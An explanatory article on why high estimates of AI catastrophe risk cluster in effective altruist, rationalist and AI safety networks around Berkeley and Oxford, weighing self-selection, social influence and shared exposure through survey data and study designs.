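# Self-selection and social influence in the clustering of AI risk views

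## The clustering of AI risk views and the explanations offered for it

An AI risk estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or something comparably bad, such as a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. As The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* explains, a person whose p(doom) is 0.1 thinks the catastrophe is 10% likely. The number expresses a degree of belief, and there is no record of past cases from which to calculate it, so two well-informed people can differ by a factor of a hundred without either making an arithmetical mistake.

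High estimates of AI risk are common in linked organisations and social circles centred on the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford, and rarer elsewhere, including among most researchers who study and build AI systems. These networks have three overlapping parts: effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good; the rationalist community, which grew up around blogs about clear thinking; and the field of AI safety, which draws much of its staff and money from the other two. Observers disagree about why concern is concentrated there. Worried people may join, joining may make people worried, or members may see evidence that others miss. The answer affects how seriously outsiders should take the networks' agreement.

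### How the networks grew

The Oxford side began in 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute with a small part of the IT entrepreneur James Martin's gift of over £70 million to the university. According to Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, colleagues there had ties outside work from the start. Bostrom and an early hire, Anders Sandberg, had both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of enthusiasts for radically improving human biology, and both lodged in the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's house. In its first years the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central to its work in the early 2010s, and Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the case for worrying about AI to a wide public. Elon Musk praised the book and later gave the institute what Ough describes as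 the first major funding for AI safety work.

The institute also contributed to the other two parts of the networks. In 2006 its staff helped to start the blog Overcoming Bias, from which LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, arose. Toby Ord, one of its senior researchers, was a founder of effective altruism, which first focused on poverty in the developing world and later also took up protecting humanity's long-run future. After the pandemic the institute moved into Trajan House, an office on the edge of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The university closed the institute in April 2024. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quotes the institute's closing statement, which lists existential risk, effective altruism and AI alignment among the ideas it helped to germinate.

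The central figure on the Berkeley side is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, at first to build AI. By 2003 Yudkowsky had concluded that giving a smarter-than-human machine human values would be a problem in itself, the M-A Chronicle reports, citing the institute's website. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (The New York Times, 2025) says Yudkowsky's essays became a manual for the rationalists. It also reports that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, which helped to get the company started. Google bought DeepMind less than four years later for $650 million. People who feared advanced AI and people who were trying to build it have shared social circles ever since.

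They also share buildings. Lighthaven, a gated complex in Berkeley, is the rationalists' de facto headquarters, according to The New York Times. It hosts MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* directs visitors to two other AI safety workspaces, Constellation and FAR Labs.

Much of the money comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving. It was the Oxford institute's biggest donor. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, reports that the funder has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer and supports Asterisk, the magazine that published Ough's history, so the networks fund some of the closest public scrutiny of themselves.

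People also move between AI companies, safety nonprofits and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer doubts that one could find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. The ties extend to Washington as well. VentureBeat noted in January 2024 that Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND and a longtime associate of effective altruism, had sat on the trust that helps govern the AI company Anthropic until the previous month.

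*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, identifies four routes by which ideas travel through these connections: online community-building (career advice and web forums), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Each can both bring in people who already lean towards worry and change people's minds.

### Membership and place

"Bay Area" and "Oxford" are mostly shorthand for membership in a community. Researchers who collect AI risk estimates usually know which event a respondent attended, which forum they read or where they have published, but seldom where they live. On an effective altruism forum, one critic of a survey of safety leaders described the respondents as holding "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" views, using the names of two office buildings for an outlook that people elsewhere can also hold.

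Most members live outside the major hubs, according to Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, which found 6.7% of respondents in London and 5.7% in the Bay Area. The periodic surveys of effective altruists are unusual in recording residence, and Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* had put the Bay Area's share at 9%. Elsey and Moss warn against reading such changes as growth or decline, since an energetic local organiser can raise a city's response rate.

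Where people live may still affect their views through their involvement in the movement. In Oxford, 72% of respondents put themselves in the highest category of engagement, compared with 49% in London. Views differ only slightly between countries. British respondents favoured causes such as AI risk and biosecurity more than Americans did by about 0.18 points, while the typical spread within each country was around 1 point. This measures which causes people prioritise, and someone can give AI top priority while estimating the risk as modest. Even so, the small difference gives little reason to think that living in one country or the other has much effect on its own.

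### The size of the gap

The median risk estimate was 25% among AI safety leaders in February 2026, 5% among machine learning researchers in late 2023, and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, in a 2022 tournament. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the first figure, from 59 attendees of a private summit. The second comes from a poll of 2,778 researchers by the organisation AI Impacts, summarised in the JLW Newsletter (2026). AI Impacts grew out of a project at Bostrom's institute, so people inside the networks produced the best-known measurement of opinion outside them.

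The three groups answered different questions. The summit's organisers asked about "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and did not specify AI as the cause. AI Impacts asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI. The superforecasters' figure covers extinction alone. In a comment under the summit survey, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the Berkeley safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agrees with a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks literal extinction is about 25% likely if a takeover happens. Multiplying those numbers gives an extinction risk of roughly 9%. One person's outlook can therefore yield 35% or 9% depending on the question, but 9% is still more than twenty times the superforecasters' median, so differences in wording leave a large part of the gap unexplained.

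The groups disagree about whether serious harm from AI would lead to the end of human control, not about whether AI is dangerous. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported forecasts for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster thought it 70% likely and the median expert 62%.

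People inside the networks also disagree widely. Answers at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. An explanation of the clustering has to account for both a higher typical answer and a wide spread around it.

### Selection, social influence and shared exposure

Selection means that differences in who joins a group, who stays and who rises in it make its average view unusual, without anyone changing their mind. The effect can be large. In an invented example, 1,000 people hear the argument for AI risk. After reflection, 900 of them put the risk at 2% and 100 put it at 30%, an average of 4.8%. One in a hundred of those at 2% then joins an AI safety group, as does one in five of those at 30%. The group has 29 members, 9 at 2% and 20 at 30%, and its average is 21%.

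Some of the clearest advocates of this explanation are sceptics within the community. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, quotes a fellow member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, who argues that someone whose first reaction is that the risk cannot exceed one in a million will do something else rather than spend years as a dissident in the field. Neuroscientists and engineers who "bounce off" in this way never develop their objections, so the arguments for worry look stronger than they would if both sides had been developed equally. The forecaster compares this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders far outnumber full-time opponents, but concedes that the imbalance doesn't show which side is right, since defenders of evolution also built up a large stock of rebuttals to creationists.

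Selection continues after entry. Attrition removes people with low risk estimates, and those who remain choose whom to promote. To join the Alignment Forum, the more exclusive offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must win "significant trust" from existing members, and the publication Transformer notes that professional work on alignment is not enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone already known. Both practices favour people whom current members find sensible, even if no one tests their opinions.

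Social influence occurs when other members change a person's view. It works through arguments, deference (adopting an estimate out of trust in the judgement of whoever holds it) and pressure to conform. Critics who regard the networks as a closed subculture are thinking of deference and pressure to conform. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, told Transformer that academics used to view the field with the suspicion they would feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer also quotes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, who warned of groupthink in studies of deceptive AI because most come from "a small set of overlapping authors". Some critics have interests of their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that political funds backed by Meta and OpenAI call the AI safety community "doomers".

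Sempere describes the pressure from within the social circle. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk by splitting the catastrophe into several steps, all of which must occur, and multiplying their probabilities. This method tends to produce lower totals, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that it is biased. Sempere thought both points deserved some weight, but felt that the circle expected Soares's reply to settle the matter. Sempere's estimate of around 10% was sceptical by the circle's standards, but it is double the median among machine learning researchers.

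Many members would say that they followed the arguments. Transformer finds that a good number of prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to enter the field. One respondent to the summit survey reasoned that competition will lead companies and countries to build superintelligence, and that humans will not keep control of something so much more capable. Such persuasion still counts as social influence here because other members supplied the argument, but the term is not meant as a criticism. A friend's visible skepticism can move an estimate as much as a friend's sound argument can, even though it is a much weaker reason to change one's mind.

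The explanation most flattering to the networks is shared exposure, meaning that members' views move together because they see the same outside evidence, and would do so even if they never spoke to one another. Many members work at or near the companies that build the most advanced models, to which outsiders have limited access. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of this argument when he claimed that "perhaps a few hundred people in the world" understood what was coming. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) replied that Aschenbrenner has roots in effective altruism.

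Shared exposure has trouble explaining how the worry began. Yudkowsky was worried by 2003 and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, well before anyone could have observed a modern language model, and Sempere argues that the early case rested on imagined systems quite unlike today's. Closeness to the technology does not reliably produce alarm either. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, builds large language models and told VentureBeat that they pose no existential threat. Shared exposure could still explain why risk estimates stayed high or rose as systems improved, and why some people joined the networks late.

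The three explanations are compatible, and a single observation can fit all of them. Sempere remarks that people who move to the Bay Area often raise their AI risk estimates, and takes this as a sign of social pressure. The pattern also fits shared exposure, because newcomers meet engineers who know what the next models can do, and selection, because people whose worry is already growing are the most likely to move. Averages alone cannot show how much each explanation contributes. In the invented group, the average rises from 21% to 26% if six of the nine unworried members leave, and to 25% if all nine stay and a year of conversation raises their estimates from 2% to 15%.

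## How to tell selection from influence

A cross-sectional survey questions each person once, so it records only what a network's members and outsiders think on the day they answer. It misses what members thought before they joined and what people who left think now, which are the points on which selection and influence make different predictions. An invented example shows how similar their other predictions can be.

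Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 AI researchers are worried about a catastrophe, and half the members of a network are worried. Under pure selection, 100 worried and 100 unworried researchers join, and nobody changes their mind. Unworried researchers outnumber worried ones nine to one, so a worried researcher must be nine times as likely to join. Under pure influence, 200 researchers join at random, 20 of them already worried, and 80 of the other 180 become worried after joining. Under pure attrition, the same random 200 join and nobody changes their mind, but 160 of the unworried members leave, so 20 of the remaining 40 are worried.

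| | Selection | Influence | Attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried members now | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Worried non-members now | 900 of 9,800 (9.2%) | 980 of 9,800 (10%) | 980 of 9,960 (9.8%) |
| Worried on joining | 100 of 200 (50%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Members who changed their minds | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Members who left | 0 | 0 | 160 |

A cross-section covers only the top two rows. The shares of non-members who are worried differ slightly, but a survey of 1,000 non-members would have a margin of error of almost two percentage points either way, which is larger than the difference.

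Asking people for their views on the day they join identifies selection, because under selection half the newcomers are already worried. It doesn't separate influence from attrition. In both cases, an organiser who surveys the newcomers, and a year later surveys whoever is still around, will record a rise from 10% to 50%. To tell the two apart, the organiser has to link each person's two answers or track down the people who left. Linked answers will show 80 conversions if influence caused the rise and none if attrition did.

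Tracking down the people who left is hard, but failing to reach them can leave the result very uncertain. Suppose the organiser in the attrition case reaches only the 40 people who stayed. If none of the missing 160 is worried, 10% of the original 200 are now worried. If all of them are, the figure is 90%. The economist Charles Manski argues for reporting such a range before assuming anything about the missing people. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he observes that stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible. Dropping the missing people from a survey without comment assumes that they resemble the people who stayed.

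### Dividing the gap into parts

With entry views and exits on record, the gap between members and outsiders splits exactly into parts:

gap now = (joiners' view at entry − outsiders' view then) + (stayers' entry view − all joiners' entry view) + (stayers' change − outsiders' change)

"Outsiders" are people who never joined, and "stayers" are joiners who are still members. The formula is true by arithmetic, because the earlier views cancel out and leave the stayers' present view minus the outsiders' present view. In the invented case, the whole gap of about 41 points falls in the entry bracket under selection. Under attrition, 40 points fall in the bracket comparing stayers with all joiners, and under influence, 40 points fall in the bracket for change.

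In a real network, entry, attrition and change would probably all contribute to the gap. Suppose 10% of outsiders and 30% of joiners are worried at the start, and 35% of the joiners who will stay are worried. Some years later, 50% of the stayers and 15% of the outsiders are worried. Of the 35-point gap, 20 points come from entry, 5 from attrition and 10 from change. Worry rose by 15 points among the stayers, but the formula subtracts the 5-point rise among outsiders over the same period, which perhaps happened because everyone had used the same chatbots.

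The last 10 points may reflect selection rather than social influence, because people who are already changing their minds may be the ones who join. In the influence case, suppose the 80 converts had started reading about AI risk shortly before they joined, had joined because of what they read, and would have become worried within the year even outside the network. The table would be the same even though the network had converted nobody. The bracket for change would also include the effect of evidence that only members see, such as what they learn from early access to a new model.

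The other bracketed terms also mix selection with influence. Someone who reads LessWrong for three years before attending a first meeting arrives with views that members helped to form, but the formula counts this as a difference at entry. If colleagues make a sceptic's life unpleasant until the sceptic quits, the formula counts this social pressure as attrition. The decomposition therefore narrows down when views diverged, but establishing why requires more evidence.

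### Why data on groups and friends are not enough

Following people for years is slow, so researchers have looked for a faster method that uses data they already have. If members of more worried groups give higher estimates of AI risk, or if friends' estimates move together, that looks like influence.

*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), which became a standard reference after its journal publication in 1993, showed that comparing groups can prove little about social influence. Manski called this difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who knows nothing about optics and sees a person and a mirror image move together cannot tell from the movements which one causes the other, or whether something else moves both, and more observations of the same kind do not help.

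*Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (Manski, 2000) uses a school to illustrate three explanations for why members of a group resemble each other. A pupil's marks may rise because classmates get good marks (an endogenous interaction) or because of the classmates' family backgrounds (a contextual interaction). Or the whole class may do well because it has a good teacher or because its pupils were alike to begin with (correlated effects). Similarly, an AI researcher's risk estimate could be high because colleagues' estimates are high, because colleagues have technical knowledge that would have the same effect whatever they believed, or because everyone in the office has tried the same unreleased model.

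A little algebra shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose each member's estimate equals a private leaning, which is the number they would give in isolation, plus *b* times the group's average estimate. Averaging over the group gives:

group average = average private leaning ÷ (1 − *b*)

A group average of 20% is then consistent with members who lean towards 20% on their own and don't influence one another (*b* = 0), with members who lean towards 10% if *b* is 0.5, and with members who lean towards 5% if *b* is 0.75. Comparing many groups can help only if the researcher can measure the characteristics behind the private leanings, and only if those characteristics are "moderately related" to the ones that define the groups, in the words of the 1993 abstract of *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. If the two sets of characteristics are the same, leanings and averages rise and fall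 together. If they are unrelated, the averages don't differ between groups, so there is nothing to compare.

The researcher also has to know in advance which group matters to each person. For someone in Berkeley it might be the office, a forum or a few close friends, and the researcher can't tell which from behaviour alone.

Manski illustrates the practical importance of *b* with a school that tutors some of its pupils. If marks depend on classmates' marks, the tutoring also helps pupils who never received it. By the same logic, if *b* is 0.5, evidence that would raise each member's estimate by 2 points in isolation raises the group's average by 4. Social influence can therefore magnify the effect of shared exposure, and it may not be possible to separate how much each contributed to the change.

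Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that data on individual friendships are not enough to tell selection from influence, even though they are more informative than group averages because they record who could have influenced whom and in what order. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and contagion is influence that travels along those ties. The paper opens with a question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him, because a shared love of thrills had brought them together, or because the bridge is collapsing and jumping is safer.

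The proof relies on a causal diagram, which can be redrawn with two AI researchers, Ana and Ben. Each has a trait that no survey records, such as a willingness to take long speculative arguments seriously. An arrow runs from each person's trait to their friendship, because people who share the trait tend to become friends. Other arrows run from each person's trait to that person's risk estimates, this year and next. The disputed arrow runs from Ana's estimate this year to Ben's estimate next year.

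Even if Ana's estimate had no effect on Ben's, it would still predict Ben's next one. A high estimate from Ana makes it likely that Ana has the trait, their friendship makes it likely that Ben has it too, and the trait will raise Ben's next estimate. Ana's trait would not help predict Ben's if the two were picked at random, but it does when they are friends, so an analysis that looks only at friends creates a link that looks like influence. Adjusting for Ben's estimate this year doesn't remove the problem, because the trait continues to affect how Ben reacts to each new AI system. Adding a third friend or assuming that all the relationships are linear doesn't remove it either.

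Shalizi and Thomas found that one test for telling influence from selection can detect influence where there is none. The test relies on one-sided friendships. If Ben names Ana as a friend but Ana doesn't name Ben, influence should run mainly from Ana to Ben, so a stronger statistical link in that direction is supposed to show influence. They ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people who had no effect on one another, and the stronger link still appeared in about 77% of the runs.

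In another of their simulations, each person had a fixed trait and a choice initially decided by a coin toss. People were linked mostly to others with the same trait and copied their neighbours at random. After a few hundred rounds the trait predicted the choice, although it had no effect on it, and later in the same run the association reversed. If mathematically trained people turn out to be more worried about AI, this would not by itself show that they see the danger more clearly. Their training may have led them to that conclusion, or they may simply have copied one another.

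*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats shared surroundings as a separate source of error, since people with ties to one another also tend to be exposed to the same outside causes. For AI risk views, this is the shared-exposure explanation. Measuring the hidden trait would solve the homophily problem, but researchers must first know what the trait is. Alternatively, they can look for situations in which something other than people's own leanings determines who meets whom.

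### Designs that come closer

The weakest useful design measures the same people more than once (a panel) and includes a comparison group. Studies of people who move are stronger, and random assignment is stronger still. Researchers have used all three designs to study beliefs other than AI risk.

Economics students make a good parallel for the panel. They tend to be more self-interested and more in favour of markets than other students, and critics have long suspected that the teaching is the cause. *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024) compared students on four intermediate microeconomics courses with students on a nutrition course. According to Girardi's summary of the study (2024), 207 of the 295 enrolled students answered questions about policy and played games for real money at the start and end of a semester. The economics students began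 with a far more favourable opinion of markets and were slightly less generous. Over the semester they changed about as much as the nutrition students.

That result favours selection. The one possible exception was that economics students became less opposed to a harsh statement about restricting immigration. *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (2019), an earlier presentation of the results, put this shift at 0.33 standard deviations, but the evidence for it was weak after a correction for testing many outcomes. Frey and Meier (2003) also followed individual students over time and attributed the greater selfishness of business students to self-selection.

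A semester is short, though, and students on an intermediate course have usually taken an introductory one, so the difference at the start may partly reflect earlier teaching. *The impact of studying economics, and other disciplines* (Goossens and Méon, 2010) covers whole degrees at a Brussels university. Students rated their agreement that people trade because both sides find it advantageous, on a scale from 1 (total agreement) to 7. New economics students averaged 2.82 and new psychology students 3.07. Final-year students averaged 2.62 in economics and 3.60 in psychology.

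The gap grew from about 0.25 to 0.99, mostly because the psychologists moved away from the economists' view. Goossens and Méon conclude that both selection and learning contributed. But university rules kept them from matching individual questionnaires, and the final-year students came from an earlier intake. The growth, about three-quarters of the final gap, could therefore reflect learning, the departure of students who disliked what they were hearing, or a difference between intakes. Many surveys of AI opinion have the same weakness.

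Some panels track friendships as well as opinions. In *Neither influence nor selection*, Wang, Lizardo and Hachen (2020) followed two groups of 196 and 483 students at the University of Notre Dame through four surveys, and used phone records to establish who was in touch with whom. Their model estimated changes in friendship and politics together. Neither selection nor influence seemed to drive the small political changes they found. Shalizi and Thomas caution that such models assume the recorded characteristics capture everything relevant, an assumption that a hidden trait would violate. About a fifth of the participants had also stopped answering by the last survey.

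Tracking people who move is a stricter test. Movers should keep their old habits if places differ because of who lives there, but drift towards the local average if the places themselves cause the differences. *Does Context Outweigh Individual Characteristics in Driving Voting Behavior?* (Cantoni and Pons, 2022) applied this test to records covering most American adults from 2008 to 2018. When people moved to another state, their turnout shifted by about 40% of the difference between the old state and the new one. Location accounted for 37% of the difference in turnout between high-turnout and low-turnout states, and for between 22% and 44% of the differences in party affiliation.

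The design works even if movers are unusual people, but it assumes that people whose habits are already changing don't pick destinations to match. Cantoni and Pons checked this by looking at the years before each move, and found no drift towards the destination's habits. Turnout jumped at the first election after the move, which suggests that voting rules and local campaigns matter, while party affiliation shifted gradually, which fits the slower influence of neighbours and friends.

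Sempere's observation that people often raise their AI risk estimates after moving to the Bay Area could become evidence of this kind if a researcher had the movers' estimates from several years before the move and compared the movers with similar people who took technology jobs in Seattle or London. If the movers' estimates were already rising before the move, that would count against explaining the rise by either social influence or special evidence in the Bay Area.

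Random assignment removes the need for such checks, because newcomers' own leanings no longer decide whom they meet. American universities come close to random assignment when they allocate rooms. Ellwood (2021) describes one such case in *College students’ political views shift closer to their roommates’ views over time*. Strother and colleagues surveyed students at two universities before their first year and again near its end. The universities considered factors such as smoking and room type when assigning roommates, but not politics. Of the 1,641 students, 24% changed their answer on a five-point scale running from far left to far right. A roommate's politics in August predicted a student's own politics in spring, even after adjusting for the student's starting position.

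Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates’ political views* (2020) adds that more than three-quarters of students with a politically different roommate didn't change their views. Of those who did, more than three-quarters moved towards the roommate. That second figure slightly overstates the effect, because a student who starts at "far left" can only move towards a roommate with any other view. The adjusted result is better evidence. Strother (2021), in *College roommates influence each other’s political ideology*, describes the typical effect as a student becoming "a little more" conservative or liberal.

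The roommates became more alike, but their average political position barely moved. The share who called themselves liberal or far left fell from 47% to 44%, and the conservative share rose from 18% to 19%. This matters for the AI case because the puzzle there is a high average level of worry. If influence ran equally in both directions, a network that began with 20 worried members and 180 unworried ones would be more likely to calm the 20 than to alarm the 180. For influence to produce the clustering, the worried side must have some advantage, such as better arguments, more prestige or control of jobs.

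A French study explains how influence and selection can reinforce each other. Sciences Po, the university that trains much of France's political elite, puts new students into groups of about 16 by alphabetical order for a week of social activities. Algan, Dalvit and colleagues (2023), in *Friendship Networks and Political Opinions*, surveyed the 2013 intake about six months later. The average distance between two students on a ten-point political scale was 1.93 points, and two students from the same group were 0.09 points closer than two from different groups. They were also 17 percentage points more likely to be friends. If the groups affected opinions only by creating friendships, a friendship brought two students a little over half a point closer (0.09 divided by 0.17).

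The effect was strongest among friends whose politics had been similar before they arrived. They joined the same political associations, and friendship mostly kept their politics from diverging. There was no significant effect on friends whose politics had started far apart. If AI safety works the same way, a network would have little effect on a committed sceptic but a considerable effect on a recruit who already half agreed. Neither selection nor influence alone would then explain the result.

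These studies concern students' politics. Many people settle their politics early, whereas AI risk is a newer question on which a newcomer may have no firm view. Professionals who hear a technical case from recognised experts might be a closer match. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compares judges' rulings before and after an economics course that almost half of US federal judges took between 1976 and 1999. According to the study's 2024 manuscript, the course often had more applicants than places and admitted judges in order of application. This limits selection but does not remove it. Econlib's *Ideas have consequences law economics edition* quotes the findings that judges who had attended used more economic language, ruled against regulators more often and imposed harsher sentences. Arguments can change what experts do, at least when the experts choose to hear them.

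### The ideal study of AI risk views

An ideal study would start before its subjects had much contact with the networks. It would recruit several thousand first-year mathematics and computer science students and ask them the same question every year for a decade, with the same wording and definition of catastrophe. It would record what they had read, whom they knew and how they responded to speculative arguments in general. It would keep paying people to answer after they left an AI safety group, because losing their answers would distort the results most. This part of the study would measure entry and attrition directly and show whether joiners' estimates were rising before they joined.

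The second part would use a lottery. Suppose an introductory AI safety programme has 1,000 suitable applicants. The researchers randomly give half of them several months in an office with established members. In a separate random draw, they give half of the applicants hands-on access to unreleased models and internal test results. So a quarter get both, a quarter get neither, and half get only one. Those who get only the models and test results must work without members' company or commentary.

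If the office raises estimates and the evidence doesn't, social influence is the better explanation. If the evidence alone raises them as much as the office and the evidence together, shared exposure is the better explanation. If neither has an effect and applicants were already far more worried than their classmates, most of the clustering comes from selection. With 500 people in each group compared, a rise in the share of worried applicants from 20% to 30% would be easy to distinguish from chance.

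The experimenters could also assign applicants at random to share an office with either worried researchers or well-informed sceptics, just as some students are randomly assigned conservative roommates and others liberal ones. If the sceptics lowered applicants' risk estimates as much as the worried researchers raised them, influence would depend on which view was in the majority. If only the worried researchers had an effect, the next step would be to test whether their arguments or their standing caused it, for instance by presenting the same arguments anonymously.

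AI companies are unlikely to give lottery winners access to unreleased models. Applicants who lose the lottery can also still read the forums and make friends in the networks, which would shrink the measured effect of the office. Existing research covers only parts of the design. Surveys of effective altruists have followed some of the same people over time, and persuasion experiments have randomised who sees an argument. Any training programme that turns people away could run a simpler version. It could ask every applicant for a risk estimate on the application form, hide the answer from the selectors, ask again a year later, and compare the people it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

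## Surveys of machine learning researchers by country, sector and familiarity

Machine learning researchers are the obvious outsiders to compare with the networks, because they know the technology well and few of them have made AI risk a special interest. The typical researcher puts the risk at about 5%, and roughly two in five put it at 10% or more, so worry about AI risk does not look peculiar to the networks. The surveys are only cross-sectional, but they give an idea of opinion among the people the networks could recruit.

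### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the 2023 results in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025, under the title *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They listed everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found email addresses for 92% of them. They wrote to 20,066 people, offered $50 for taking part and sent at least four reminders. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

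Almost every respondent answered two questions about catastrophe. In one, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. The median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, although the mean in 2022 was 14%.

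The other question was about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent received one of three versions of it at random. The wording and averages come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
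| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The medians in the middle row are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to picture. But the medians make the inconsistency look larger than it is. People answer in round numbers, and hardly anyone chose a figure between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group gives at least 10%. Here, a rise in that share from 47% to 51% was enough to double the median.

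The spread of answers matters more than the median for explaining the networks. In the top row, half the respondents answered 5% or less, but the mean was 16.2%, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. A network that drew its members evenly from the more worried half of machine learning researchers would start with an average at least that high. The average at the February 2026 summit of safety leaders was 34%. Selection could therefore account for most of the gap between the summit and researchers overall without anyone changing their mind. AI Impacts didn't record who belonged to the networks, so we can't tell from its survey whether selection did.

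These answers are now three years old and predate every current AI model. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". A Manifold prediction market on the results, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), had its deadline extended in March 2026 because they had not been published. In November 2026, Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 AI models the question in the table's top row, and its human benchmark was still the 1,321 researchers who had answered in 2023.

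### Differences by region, sector and prior thought

Grace and colleagues also broke down the answers by where respondents took their first degree, whether they worked in academia or industry, and how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The figures below are medians.

| Group | Extinction or disempowerment | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
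| First degree in Asia | 10% | 5% |
| First degree in North America | 5% | 5% |
| First degree in Europe | 5% | no separate figure |
| Academia | 5% | 5% |
| Industry | 5% | 5% |
| Had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" | 9% | 5% |
| Had thought "a little" or "very little" | 5% | 5% |

People who studied far from both Berkeley and Oxford gave the highest regional median for extinction. The doubling deserves little weight, because a few percentage points more people answering 10% could produce it, and the difference disappears on the other question.

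Researchers with Asian degrees were also more hopeful in some respects. Their median probability for an "extremely good" outcome was 15%, against 10% for North Americans, and they gave less probability to outcomes that were bad on balance. They expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years sooner than everyone else. They seem to expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad, which differs from the pessimism common in the networks.

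The nearly flat pattern across regions counts against the crudest version of the influence explanation, in which people take the risk seriously only after mixing with members. If that were so, estimates should fall towards zero with distance from the hubs. But the region of someone's first degree is a poor measure of distance, since a graduate of a university in Beijing or Delhi may have worked in California for the past decade. People can also encounter the arguments without meeting members. By October 2023 researchers everywhere had used ChatGPT or read about it, and two open letters on AI risk had made headlines around the world. Shared exposure of that kind could make opinions more similar across continents.

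The category "Asia" also combines China with India, Japan and many other countries, so the 10% figure can't be read as Chinese opinion. A survey of researchers working in China, conducted in Chinese and using the same definition of catastrophe, would be a much better test of whether the concern depends on contact with the networks. Even if its results exactly matched those from other countries, they would describe only typical researchers and would not explain the networks' much higher estimates.

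If the shared-exposure explanation is right and seeing the newest systems up close causes worry, researchers in industry should be more worried than those in academia. In 2023 they were about as worried. This is a rough test, because "industry" includes both the few companies that build the most advanced models and every firm that uses machine learning to place advertisements or route lorries.

Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a slightly higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment (9%) than those who had thought little about it (5%). Reflection may improve a forecast, but Grace and colleagues warn that "people who think a lot may do so because they are concerned". Many researchers will also have read Bostrom, Yudkowsky or their critics while thinking about the question, so the networks will already have had some influence on their thinking.

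Even the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave a median of 9%, far below the safety leaders' 25%. Thinking about the question more doesn't seem, by itself, to bring a typical researcher most of the way to the networks' view.

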